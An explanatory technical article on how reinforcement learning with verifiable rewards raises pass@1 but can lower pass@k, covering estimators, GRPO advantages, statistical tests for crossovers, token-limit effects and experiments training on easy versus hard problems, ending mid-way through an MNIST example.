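# Why reinforcement learning on easy problems can reduce pass@k in language models

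## What pass@k measures and how reinforcement learning changes it

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or code with unit tests. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and an update to the model then makes the right attempts more likely. Developers have used RLVR to build models known for long step-by-step reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1, and it usually raises the share of problems a model gets right on a single attempt.

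Reinforcement learning can also reduce the share of problems a model solves when it has many attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RLVR-trained models with their base models, the same models before that training. As training went on, average accuracy rose while the number of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported a milder effect, in which reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over many attempts but left the chance of getting at least one correct answer about the same. On a single problem, a model that does better on each attempt also does better over many attempts. Across a set of problems, however, average accuracy can rise while the share solved in many attempts falls, because gains on some problems can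 outweigh losses on others in the average.

### Definition and estimation

Take one problem and one model, and let p be the probability that a single attempt is correct. This is the model's success rate on that problem. All of k independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a set of problems, pass@k is the average of this quantity, and pass@1 is average accuracy. The success rate depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. Temperature controls how randomly each token is chosen, and the maximum response length matters because graders count an attempt that runs out of tokens as wrong. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) reports that the length limit alone can determine which of two models looks better at large k.

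Suppose a set contains two problems. The base model solves problem A with probability 0.30 and problem B with probability 0.02. After training, the probabilities are 0.90 for A and 0.0005 for B.

| Attempts (k) | Base model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.56 |

The trained model leads up to k = 6 and trails from k = 7 onwards, a pattern known as a crossover. At k = 1, the large gain on A outweighs the fall on B, which lowers average accuracy by only about one percentage point. At k = 256, the gain on A adds almost nothing to pass@k, because the base model was already almost certain to solve A in that many attempts. But the chance of solving B at least once drops from 0.994 to 0.12.

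A set's pass@1 therefore does not determine its pass@k. Putting the trained model's average accuracy of 0.45 into the formula would give a pass@256 of practically 1, but the true figure is 0.56. At large k, the result depends mostly on how many problems have very low success rates and how low those rates are. In Yang's example, a problem with a success rate of 0.01 has a pass@256 of 0.92 and one with a rate of 0.0001 has a pass@256 of 0.025, though an ordinary accuracy score would not show the difference between the two rates.

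Nobody observes p directly. Researchers draw n attempts per problem, count the c correct ones, and estimate. The standard estimator comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of all k-sized subsets of the n attempts that contain no correct attempt. The estimator is unbiased whenever n ≥ k. Putting the observed rate c/n into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives values that are too low on average, because the failure probability (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p and sampling noise in the observed rate therefore raises its average. The gap can be large. With one correct attempt in 200 and k = 100, the estimator gives 0.50 and the substitution gives 0.39.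 A problem with no correct attempt gets an estimate of zero whatever its true success rate, so "unsolved" in this literature always means unsolved in some stated number of attempts.

Pass@k is the score a system would reach if it generated k attempts and a perfect judge picked a correct one whenever there was one. It is therefore an upper limit for any real method of choosing among the attempts, such as a majority vote or a learned ranking model. If training lowers that limit, better selection cannot recover the difference. On the Codex programming problems, Chen, Tworek and colleagues report that a fine-tuned version of the model solved 37.7% with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when unit tests were used to pick the answer, and 44.5% when the pick was the attempt to which the model assigned the highest probability.

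In mathematics, pass@k at large k may somewhat overstate what a model can solve, because faulty reasoning can produce the right number and more attempts make that more likely. Yue and colleagues checked this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to grade-school problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On a harder competition set the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, but these samples are too small to support much of a conclusion.

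### One step of training

A single RLVR step runs as follows.

1. The current model generates a group of complete attempts, called rollouts, for each problem in a batch. Groups of 8 or 16 are common, and Shao and colleagues used 64. Because the rollouts come from the model now in training, the method is on-policy.
2. A program checks each final answer and assigns a reward, usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.
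3. The algorithm converts the rewards into advantages. An advantage is a number attached to a rollout that sets how strongly, and in which direction, the update will change that rollout's probability.
4. An optimiser adjusts the model's parameters, raising the probability of the tokens in rollouts with positive advantages and lowering it for rollouts with negative ones. Most versions clip the update so that no token's probability moves too far at once. Some add a KL penalty, a term that discourages the model from moving away from a reference model.

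The updated model then generates the next batch. This loop increases the expected reward, which with 0/1 rewards is the average success rate over the training problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is pass@1. By that measure, the change from 0.16 to 0.45 in the two-problem example is a clear success. The model almost stops producing correct answers to problem B, but this barely lowers the reward.

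The most common algorithm in this research is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Shao and colleagues introduced. It scores each rollout against the others in its own group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

With 0/1 rewards, the expression simplifies to an advantage of +√((1 − s)/s) for every correct rollout and −√(s/(1 − s)) for every wrong one, where s is the share of correct rollouts in the group. Mroueh (2025) derives this from the underlying success rate in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, and *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives the same derivation for a finite group.

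Suppose the model gets 7 of 8 rollouts right. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +0.38 and the wrong one has an advantage of about −2.65. If only 1 of 8 is right, the correct rollout gets about +2.65 and each wrong one gets about −0.38. Mroueh interprets this as a sensible adaptive scheme, in which training mostly penalises rare failures on problems the model has nearly mastered and mostly reinforces rare successes on problems it is far from mastering.

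The one failure gets a much larger push than any single correct rollout, but the seven correct rollouts at +0.38 together add up to the same 2.65. On an easy problem, then, half of the total push raises the probability of solutions the model already produces most of the time. The push also shrinks slowly as problems get easier. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) shows that GRPO's gradient for a problem scales with √(p(1 − p)), multiplied by a term for how much the correct and wrong rollouts differ. The square root is 0.50 for a problem the model solves half the time and still 0.33 for one it solves seven times in eight. By this factor, a problem at 7 of 8 carries two thirds of the maximum weight, the same as a problem at 1 of 8. Measurements suggest that easy problems can carry even more weight in practice. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, trained a 3-billion-parameter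 model separately on subsets of different difficulty and found larger gradients on the easier ones.

### Groups without a signal, and what counts as easy

If all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The problem then gives GRPO no direct signal, and the model's behaviour on it can change only through updates on other problems or through a KL penalty, if there is one. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *DAPO* that the share of all-correct groups keeps growing during training. Their system therefore discards all-correct and all-wrong groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. According to *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), a side effect is a bias towards a narrow band of problems of medium difficulty.

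How often a problem yields a mixed group depends on its success rate. With eight rollouts and a success rate of 0.90, all eight are correct 43% of the time, so the problem produces an update on the other 57% of visits. At a rate of 0.99, it produces an update on only about 8% of visits. The easy problems that matter for training are therefore the ones the model solves often but not always.

At the other end, a problem with a success rate of 0.02 produces at least one correct rollout on about 15% of visits, and a problem at 0.0005 on about one visit in 250. These figures are pass@8. In general, the probability that a group of G rollouts contains at least one correct rollout is pass@G. The measure therefore also shows how likely training is to find a success to learn from. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), a study of training on hard problems, uses it this way. When a problem becomes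 harder to solve, as B does in the example, it also becomes harder to relearn.

Whether a problem is easy or hard depends on the model, and it can change as the model trains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues sort training problems into nine buckets by how many of 8 rollouts are correct. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, for 20 passes over a standard set of competition-style problems. The share of problems with at least 7 correct rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Training that starts on a broad mix of difficulties can therefore end up mostly on easy problems without anyone changing the data.

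Studies draw the line in different places, and the differences are large enough to matter:

- Qu and colleagues call a problem hard if the base model's pass@k is near zero even for large k, and easy otherwise. In their experiments on mixing the two, "easy" problems have a success rate of about 30% over 128 rollouts and "easier" ones about 60%. They let rollouts run to as many as 32,000 tokens, because cutting responses short makes solvable problems look hard.
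- Nguyen and colleagues rank problems by the accuracy of a model that has already been through reinforcement learning, from 64 responses per problem, and drop every problem that this model never solves. Their hard set is what remains difficult after training, without the most extreme cases.
- Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, keep only problems that the starting model solves in 1 to 7 of 8 rollouts, which removes both ends before training begins.

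These conventions can classify the same problem very differently. A problem with a success rate of 0.02 would have no successes in 8 rollouts 85% of the time, which would put it in the lowest bucket. In 128 attempts, it would have at least one success 92% of the time, which would make it easy by the definition in *POPE*. Two studies can therefore both report an effect of "hard problems" after training on quite different material.

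### Diversity is a separate quantity

Researchers often treat pass@k at large k as a measure of diversity, meaning how many different solutions or answers a model produces across attempts. The two are related, but Rath and colleagues point out that, for a given k, pass@k on a problem depends only on p, the probability that a single attempt is correct. Two models that each solve a problem half the time have the same pass@k at every k, even if one always uses the same method and the other spreads its correct attempts evenly over five.

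A measure of diversity has to compare the correct attempts with each other. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, propose using the probability that two correct attempts at the same problem are different solutions. This equals 1 − (q₁² + q₂² + …), where q₁, q₂ and so on are the shares of the correct probability that go to each distinct solution. The single-method model above scores 0 and the five-method model scores 0.8. Counting the distinct correct solutions in a fixed number of attempts would be simpler, but that count also rises with accuracy, so it can increase while the correct solutions become more alike.

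In practice, pass@k does not always reflect how varied a model's correct answers are. d'Aliberti and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 128 graph-colouring problems, each with several valid answers, and sampled eight attempts at each. All 1,024 attempts were correct, so pass@8 was perfect, but the model produced an average of only 1.16 distinct colourings per problem. Rath and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics in two ways, using GRPO or fine-tuning on the model's own shortest correct attempt. The GRPO model's correct solutions were less varied in wording, with 44% of three-word sequences unique, against 51% for the other model. Its pass@32 was 0.969, against 0.972. The test used only 100 problems and could have missed a real gap of two or three percentage points, so it does not establish that the models' pass@32 was equal, but it found no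 detectable difference in pass@32 despite a clear difference in diversity.

Diversity seems naturally linked to pass@k partly because making outputs more random does help at large k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, and they attributed the benefit of the higher temperature at large k to more diverse samples. This is consistent with the formula, because changing the temperature changes p, the probability that a single sample is correct. When a model's most probable answer is wrong, spreading probability over more answers may raise p from almost zero to a small value, which is enough at k = 100. When the most probable answer is right, spreading probability lowers p, which hurts pass@1 but hardly affects pass@100.

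Diversity thus affects pass@k only through the model's success rate on each problem. A model can lose most of its ways of solving a problem without lowering pass@k, as long as the probability of the lost solutions shifts to the correct ones that remain. The loss in pass@k comes when probability shifts from correct answers to wrong ones on a problem where correct answers were already unlikely.

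## How large the loss is and when it is statistically real

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues published the first broad comparison of RLVR-trained models with their base models at large k, and how often such losses outweigh the gains became a matter of debate. Earlier reports of a flat or falling pass@k, including *DeepSeekMath*, had each covered a single model. The new study covered four base models in mathematics: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (7B, 14B and 32B) and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The trained versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection of models trained with GRPO on grade-school and competition problems. The study also included two models with stronger competition results (Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B), two coding models and one model that reads images.

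Yue and colleagues drew 128 attempts per problem on most of their six mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on the AMC and AIME competition sets. On every benchmark, the trained model led at k = 1 and the base model overtook it after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which has many physics problems, the 32B base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19. The coding and image tests gave similar curves. The gap remained when the researchers raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's, which improved its pass@k only slightly.

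They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition-style problems and, as training progressed, tested it on 821 held-out problems from the same source and on MATH-500, an easier set.

| GRPO steps | Held-out pass@1 | Held-out pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.962 |
| 150 | 0.251 | 0.683 | 0.972 |
| 300 | 0.271 | 0.666 | 0.960 |
| 450 | 0.283 | 0.639 | 0.954 |

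Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 had hardly changed. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by three points and lowered pass@256 by more than four. The early gain therefore did not require the loss in pass@256. In a comparison of six algorithms, which used the 150-step model for GRPO, three algorithms slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the held-out problems, and all six exceeded it on MATH-500.

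Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions its base model can already produce, and that the base model sets an upper bound on what the trained model can solve. The trained model solved 19 AIME problems, all of which were among the 23 that the base model solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though this check used only two problems. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 had higher pass@k than its base model across the whole range of k.

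The upper bound is a much stronger claim than the crossover, and the study's own data contain an exception to it. Of about fifty coding problems that the paper lists individually, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed.

### Testing a whole curve at once

The difference between 23 and 19 AIME problems comes from four problems. If gains and losses were equally likely, four changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight. Most published crossovers appear as two curves on a plot, sometimes with an error bar at each k. Yang argues that such plots cannot show whether the crossing is real.

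A crossover means that one model leads at small k and trails at larger k. Separate error bars test one k at a time, so a reader who scans hundreds of values of k is more likely to find a difference that is due to chance. The usual correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, is too strict here because neighboring values such as pass@60 and pass@61 come from the same attempts, are almost equal, and hardly count as two tests. Separate error bars for each model also include the variation in difficulty between problems, much of which cancels when the models are compared on the same problems.

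Yang therefore uses the paired difference curve D(k), which is the trained model's pass@k minus the base model's on the same problems. The procedure has four steps.

1. For every problem and every k, estimate the difference in pass@k between the two models. The average over problems is the estimate of D(k).
2. Simulate the sampling noise. Draw one random number per problem from a standard normal distribution, multiply that problem's deviation from the average curve by it at every k, and average over problems. Repeat this 4,000 times. Because each problem keeps the same random number along its whole curve, the simulated noise has the same correlation across k as the data.
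3. In each repetition, record the largest deviation at any k, measured in standard errors. Let c be the value that 95% of the repetitions stay below.
4. Draw a band of D(k) ± c standard errors.

The band covers the entire true curve with about 95% confidence. It establishes a crossover if it lies wholly above zero at some k and wholly below zero at a larger k. In one of Yang's comparisons, with k up to 128, the standard-error multiplier c was about 2.55, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary error bar at a single k and about 3.5 if the error rate were divided by 128. The dominance test checks only whether the trained model is behind at any k, so it can detect a loss even when the band does not establish a crossover.

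Yang applied both to nine public RLVR models at token limits between 3,000 and 16,000, using 500 problems from MATH-500 and 500 from a public training set. The nine included all four SimpleRL-Zoo models from the 2025 study. Each of these four had a lower estimated pass@k than its base model, starting at a k between 25 and 74. Only the 7B model passed the band criterion. The upper edge of its band was below zero from k = 114, but by less than 0.001. Its dominance test gave p = 0.017. With four models tested, the Holm correction, which tightens the threshold as the number of tests grows, requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.0125, so none of the nine models had an established crossover after correction.

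This does not refute the 2025 results. Yang used different problems and an 8,000-token limit for those four models, where Yue and colleagues had allowed about 16,000, and did not retest the nine-point gap on Minerva. The decline in the table above, from 0.691 to 0.639 on 821 problems, is also hard to attribute to chance in the choice of problems. It is a net loss of about 43 problems, and for that to be within ordinary chance variation, about 480 of the 821 would have had to change between solved and unsolved. However, the decline comes from a single training run, and another run might produce a larger or smaller loss.

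### Why more problems help more than more attempts

A test that finds no crossover may have been too weak to detect one. Yang estimated the chance of detection by simulating data from models fitted to each comparison. For ProRL-1.5B, a small model from an unusually long RLVR run, the fitted loss at k = 256 was just under one point with a 16,000-token limit. With 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each, the dominance test would detect a loss of that size only 21% of the time.

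The remedy follows from the variance of the estimated difference. With m problems,

variance of D(k) = (1/m) × (variation between problems + noise within problems)

Variation between problems is how much the true effect of training differs from one problem to the next. Noise within problems comes from the limited number of attempts at each. More attempts per problem reduce only the error from noise within problems, while more problems reduce the error from both sources. In Yang's simulation of another small model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, about a million attempts detected the loss 88% of the time at a strict threshold when spread over 4,000 problems, but 49% of the time when spread over 1,000.

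The limit is easiest to see when k equals the number of attempts drawn. The difference in solved problems is then the number that only the trained model solved minus the number that only the base model solved. Take a set of 30 problems with 64 attempts at each. If the number solved falls from 20 to 19, pass@64 falls from 0.667 to 0.633, a loss of more than three points. More attempts could show whether the loss of that one problem is real, but not whether training does harm on problems of this kind in general, because there would still be only 30 of them. A true loss of two points would lower the number solved in such a set by 0.6 on average.

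Small test sets can mislead about more than pass@k. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), an account of runs on one or a few processors, mentions an evaluation in which the ranking of results changed when the number of samples grew from 36 to 500.

### Attempts that run out of tokens

Even a large test can produce the wrong result if it cuts attempts off too early. Base models often write longer or less orderly solutions than their trained versions, so a tight length limit usually causes more of their attempts to fail. Yang ran DeepScaleR-1.5B and its base model on the same 1,000 problems at three length limits. In the table, a positive difference means the trained model is ahead.

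| Token limit | Unfinished attempts, base / trained | Difference at k = 1 | Difference at largest k | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% / 12.2% | +0.191 | +0.005 (k = 64) | none |
| 16,000 | 15.5% / 1.9% | +0.083 | −0.011 (k = 256) | visible from k = 27, not established |
| 32,000 | 5.6% / 0.4% | +0.076 | −0.015 (k = 64) | established, starting between k = 9 and k = 33 |

An 8,000-token limit hides the crossover and exaggerates the benefit of training. More than half of the apparent gain at k = 1 disappears when the base model has 16,000 tokens to finish.

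A token limit can also create a loss. On 542 coding problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR-1.5B and ProRL-1.5B both improved on their base model at k = 1 and showed no statistically significant loss. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, the base model left half of its attempts unfinished, while the trained models left between 61% and 82% unfinished. Both trained models then scored significantly below the base model at every k up to 64.

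Raising the token limit does not always help a model finish its answers. The 1.5B version of Qwen2.5 failed to finish 78% of its attempts at 8,000 tokens and 77% at 32,000, because it often does not stop at all. Two RLVR models trained from it had far higher pass@k at every k tested. They had learned, in part, to end their answers, so this comparison is weak evidence of whether the base model could solve the problems.

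### A cleaner test on 1,060 problems

Yang's most careful test of public models used 1,060 competition problems, none of them in DeepScaleR's training set. It allowed 128 attempts per problem, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The analysis plan was fixed before sampling began. The two 1.5B models share one base model, and the two 7B models share another.

| Trained model | pass@1, trained / base | Difference at k = 1 | Difference at k = 128 | Start of the established loss |
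|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 0.68 / 0.60 | +0.076 | −0.020 | between k = 11 and k = 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 0.72 / 0.60 | +0.114 | −0.021 | between k = 12 and k = 63 |
| AceReason-7B | 0.80 / 0.74 | +0.053 | +0.008 | none |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 0.78 / 0.74 | +0.037 | −0.001 | none |

Both small models' pass@k curves crossed the base model's, with dominance p-values below 0.003 that remain significant after correction for four tests. The losses are modest, a net 21 and 22 problems out of 1,060, and come from a small minority of problems that the trained model stopped solving altogether. Unfinished attempts are unlikely to explain the losses, because the base model ran out of tokens on 7.8% of its attempts and the trained models on less than 1%, which biases the comparison against finding a loss. DeepScaleR's crossover was still established when Yang assumed that up to 83% of the base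 model's failed, unfinished attempts would have succeeded.

AceReason-7B was ahead of its base model at every k up to 128. Skywork-OR1-7B ended level with its base model, although it ran out of tokens more often. These results are not enough to show that larger models escape the loss, because there are only two models of each size and they also differ in training recipe. Within the SimpleRL-Zoo family, where the recipe is nearly constant, the estimates for Qwen2.5 turned negative at 7B, 14B and 32B.

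### Controlled runs to 4,096 attempts

Public models differ in their base model, data, length of training and algorithm, so Yang trained five models from the same base, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using problems from one pool of 8,000. Four used GRPO for 100 updates, with groups of 4, 8 or 16 rollouts. One of these four had a KL penalty ten times weaker than the others. The fifth model used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce given solutions, on the 1,405 problems in the pool that came with solutions.

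A first evaluation, with 256 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, was inconclusive. The power calculation had predicted this, since such a test had at most a 7% chance of detecting the loss for runs like these. Yang then had every model make 256 attempts at each of 3,000 new problems. On 700 of these, at least one model succeeded in at most 8 of its 256 attempts, and all the models made 4,096 fresh attempts at each of those problems. Every model would almost certainly solve the other 2,300 within 4,096 attempts, so they could not affect the comparison at that number of attempts.

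| Training | First k behind the base model | Dominance p | Net problems at k = 4,096 | 95% band, in problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 214 | 0.043 | −10 | −29 to +9 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 178 | 0.008 | −17 | −37 to +3 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 234 | 0.045 | −16 | −36 to +4 |
| GRPO, groups of 4, weak KL penalty | 216 | 0.075 | −14 | −33 to +5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | never | 1.00 | +24 | +7 to +41 |

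In the estimates, all four GRPO models fell behind near k = 200 and were still behind at k = 4,096, but only the model with groups of 8 has an established crossover, which starts somewhere between k = 95 and k = 791. The models with groups of 4 and 16 pass the dominance test at the 5% level but would fail it after correction for four tests, and the model with the weak KL penalty fails even without the correction. At k = 4,096, all four bands include zero. The four results are also not independent, because the models share a base model, a training pool and a test set.

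Supervised fine-tuning raised pass@1 by about 12 points, roughly half the 23-point gain from GRPO with groups of 8, and its band stayed above zero at every k. Training on problems from this pool therefore does not always reduce pass@k. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of on-policy training, because the supervised model learned from fewer problems and from solutions written by someone else. Those solutions may include methods that the base model rarely or never produces.

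Sampling to 4,096 attempts was necessary. Yang had first fitted a statistical model to the 256-attempt data and recorded its predictions for k = 4,096. It predicted a lead for GRPO with groups of 4 and a deficit for supervised fine-tuning, but the opposite happened in both cases. A sample of 256 attempts can't reliably distinguish a success rate of 0.001 from one of 0.00001, because both usually produce no successes. In 4,096 attempts, the first gives a 98% chance of at least one success and the second a 4% chance.

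### Lucky guesses and faulty reasoning

All of these mathematics tests grade only the final answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that this overstates the ability of base models, which often reach the right number through wrong or incomplete reasoning. The effect could be substantial at large k. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random from that range would have a pass@1,024 of about 0.64.

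Wen and colleagues propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which uses the standard estimator but counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning before it, are right. They compared DAPO-32B with its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, at up to 1,024 attempts, using a smaller reasoning model to judge each solution several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as in the 2025 study. On CoT-Pass@K, DAPO-32B scored clearly higher at every k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The AIME 2025 results are stronger evidence because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended.

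The models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, since the base model soon found sound solutions to most problems, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a few of them can produce a visible gap. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes, though they checked its verdicts by hand on some of the hardest problems. If it tended to reject sound but badly formatted solutions, it would lower the base model's score in particular.

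Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection. As described earlier, they read rare correct answers to a small sample of problems and found sound reasoning for most of the problems, for both base and trained models. They also removed AIME problems that a model could occasionally answer without written reasoning, and the curves followed a similar pattern on the 18 that remained. Their strongest reply comes from programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck, and the base models still overtook the trained ones. But they judged those crossings by eye, without the kind of statistical test Yang later introduced, and Yang's own coding comparison at 8,000 tokens did not establish a crossover.

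Wen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect better reasoning from training that rewards only answers. Suppose that sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and unsound reasoning with a lower probability β. Let r be the share of attempts with sound reasoning and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. For a large group, the expected GRPO advantages are then

sound reasoning: (1 − r)(α − β)/σ

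unsound reasoning: −r(α − β)/σ

The first is positive and the second negative, so on average the update favours sound reasoning even though no program checks the reasoning. The argument applies to one training problem at a time and requires a group with both right and wrong answers. It does not cover the update's effect on other problems, where a loss in pass@k can arise. Training also does not remove faulty reasoning quickly. In the researchers' own run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time after 180 steps, but a substantial share of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

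Lucky guesses probably account for some of the base models' advantage in mathematics, especially at very large k and on problems with few possible answers. Almost all of Yang's problems required free-form answers, and none of the 1,060 or the 3,000 was multiple choice, which makes blind guessing much less likely to succeed. But faulty reasoning can still lead to the right expression, and at k = 4,096 a problem counts as solved if this happens in just one sample. Luck of this kind may explain why the base models solved some of the 10 to 17 problems that the GRPO models lost.

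### Larger models

The models in these experiments have at most 32 billion parameters, and most are far smaller than those that companies deploy. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a production system from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. It trained the model further on code, then used large-scale reinforcement learning on software tasks. During reinforcement learning, the model's average score on held-out tasks rose, and so did its best-of-K score, the best result among K attempts. Cursor concludes that reinforcement learning increased the range of correct solutions the model could reach, as well as its reliability.

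This is a clear counterexample to the idea that reinforcement learning must lower one score to raise the other, but it may not hold at every K. In the tests above, established losses began anywhere from about ten attempts to several hundred, so a score that rises at a small K could still fall at a larger one. Besides correctness, the rewards measured how concise the code was and whether it followed good engineering practice.

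Cursor's training also differed from the academic runs in more than size. Cursor never trained on the same prompt twice, gave more weight to harder tasks late in training, and did not divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Yue and colleagues, by contrast, saw the largest drop in pass@256 when a 7B model kept training on a fixed set of 2,000 problems.

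## Experiments that train on easy and hard problems separately

Most of the runs described so far used training sets of mixed difficulty, so they cannot show whether the easy problems cause the drop in pass@k. In the most direct test, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model separately on easy problems, hard problems and the full set, and compared pass@128.

The researchers used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions, and the 7,500 training questions of MATH, a dataset of competition-style math problems. They ranked the problems by the accuracy of a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, and dropped those it never solved. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on each difficulty group. The runs in the table lasted 512 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty.

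| Training set | OlympiadBench pass@128 | Minerva pass@128 | MATH-500 pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.77 | 53.91 | 94.31 |
| Full set | 67.87 (−0.90) | 48.83 (−5.08) | 93.24 (−1.07) |
| Hard only | 69.87 (+1.10) | 52.98 (−0.93) | 94.51 (+0.20) |
| Easy only | 66.38 (−2.39) | 49.18 (−4.73) | 92.47 (−1.84) |

Easy-only training lowered pass@128 on all three test sets, while hard-only training left it close to the base model's. The usual versions of these test sets contain about 1,450 problems in total. Assuming those versions were used, the easy-only model solved a net 38 fewer problems than the base model, the model trained on the full set solved 25 fewer, and the hard-only model solved 6 more. Chance variation in the choice of test problems could explain a net loss of 38 if about 380 problems had changed between solved and unsolved, which is unlikely. The gap of 13 between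 the easy-only and full-set models is much weaker evidence, because about 45 such changes would be enough to explain it. On Minerva, the full-set model solved about one problem fewer than the easy-only model, so adding harder problems did not visibly reduce the loss there.

This calculation doesn't account for variation between training runs. Nguyen and colleagues ran each configuration once, and the loss might be larger or smaller in a second easy-only run.

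Part of the advantage of training on hard problems may come from smaller updates. Hard-only training had smaller gradients and produced little improvement even on its own training problems, and a model that has barely changed will have roughly its old pass@128. Comparing the runs at equal gains in pass@1, or at equal distance from the base model, would separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of update size. The hard set also contained only problems that a trained model could sometimes solve, so the experiment did not test training on problems that remain unsolved after training.

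Results from a second model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, partly support this finding. Training on the full set lowered its pass@128 from 61.0 to 50.4 on OlympiadBench and from 91.3 to 83.4 on MATH-500. Training only on hard problems caused smaller drops, to 57.8 and 89.1. Pass@128 on Minerva barely changed in either run. This model had no easy-only run, so the evidence that easy problems alone lower pass@128 comes from a single run of one other 3B model.

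### Longer training on hard problems

Nguyen and colleagues then extended the hard-only run from 512 to 2,048 steps. Pass@k fell, though they had expected it to keep rising, and average accuracy on MATH-500 fell too. But pass@128 rose steadily on the test problems that the base model had never solved. The model was learning to solve new problems while forgetting how to solve others.

Some of that rise would occur without any learning. A problem that the model never solved in one set of samples may still have a small positive success rate, so a fresh set will sometimes contain a success. But this effect would be about the same size at every checkpoint, so it cannot explain a steady increase.

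The balance between gains and losses therefore depends on the test set. The base model already solves 94% of MATH-500 within 128 attempts, so training can add fewer than 30 newly solved problems but could lose some of the roughly 470 already solved. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is why other researchers have seen long reinforcement learning runs raise pass@k on unfamiliar tasks, where the base model solves few problems that training could make it fail.

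Forgetting also occurred in a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained it only on problems it had failed in all 128 attempts, its performance on easier problems dropped substantially (*IsoCompute Playbook*). Adding easy problems to the training set prevented most of the drop. Training only on hard problems is therefore risky as a default, even if it protects pass@128 for the first few hundred steps.

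### A model that stays close to its starting point

Models improve much more readily on problems they can already solve. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to primacy bias, a tendency of neural networks to keep relying on what they learned first. They demonstrate the bias in a setting where they controlled what the model learned early.

One experiment used a network trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST image collection, with unequal numbers of each digit. The frequency of the i-th most common digit was proportional to i^(−1.2), so the most common made up about 41% of the examples and the rarest less than 3%. This made common digits easy for the network and rare ones hard. The network was then trained further with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for the right digit, on mostly common digits, mostly rare digits or equal numbers of each.

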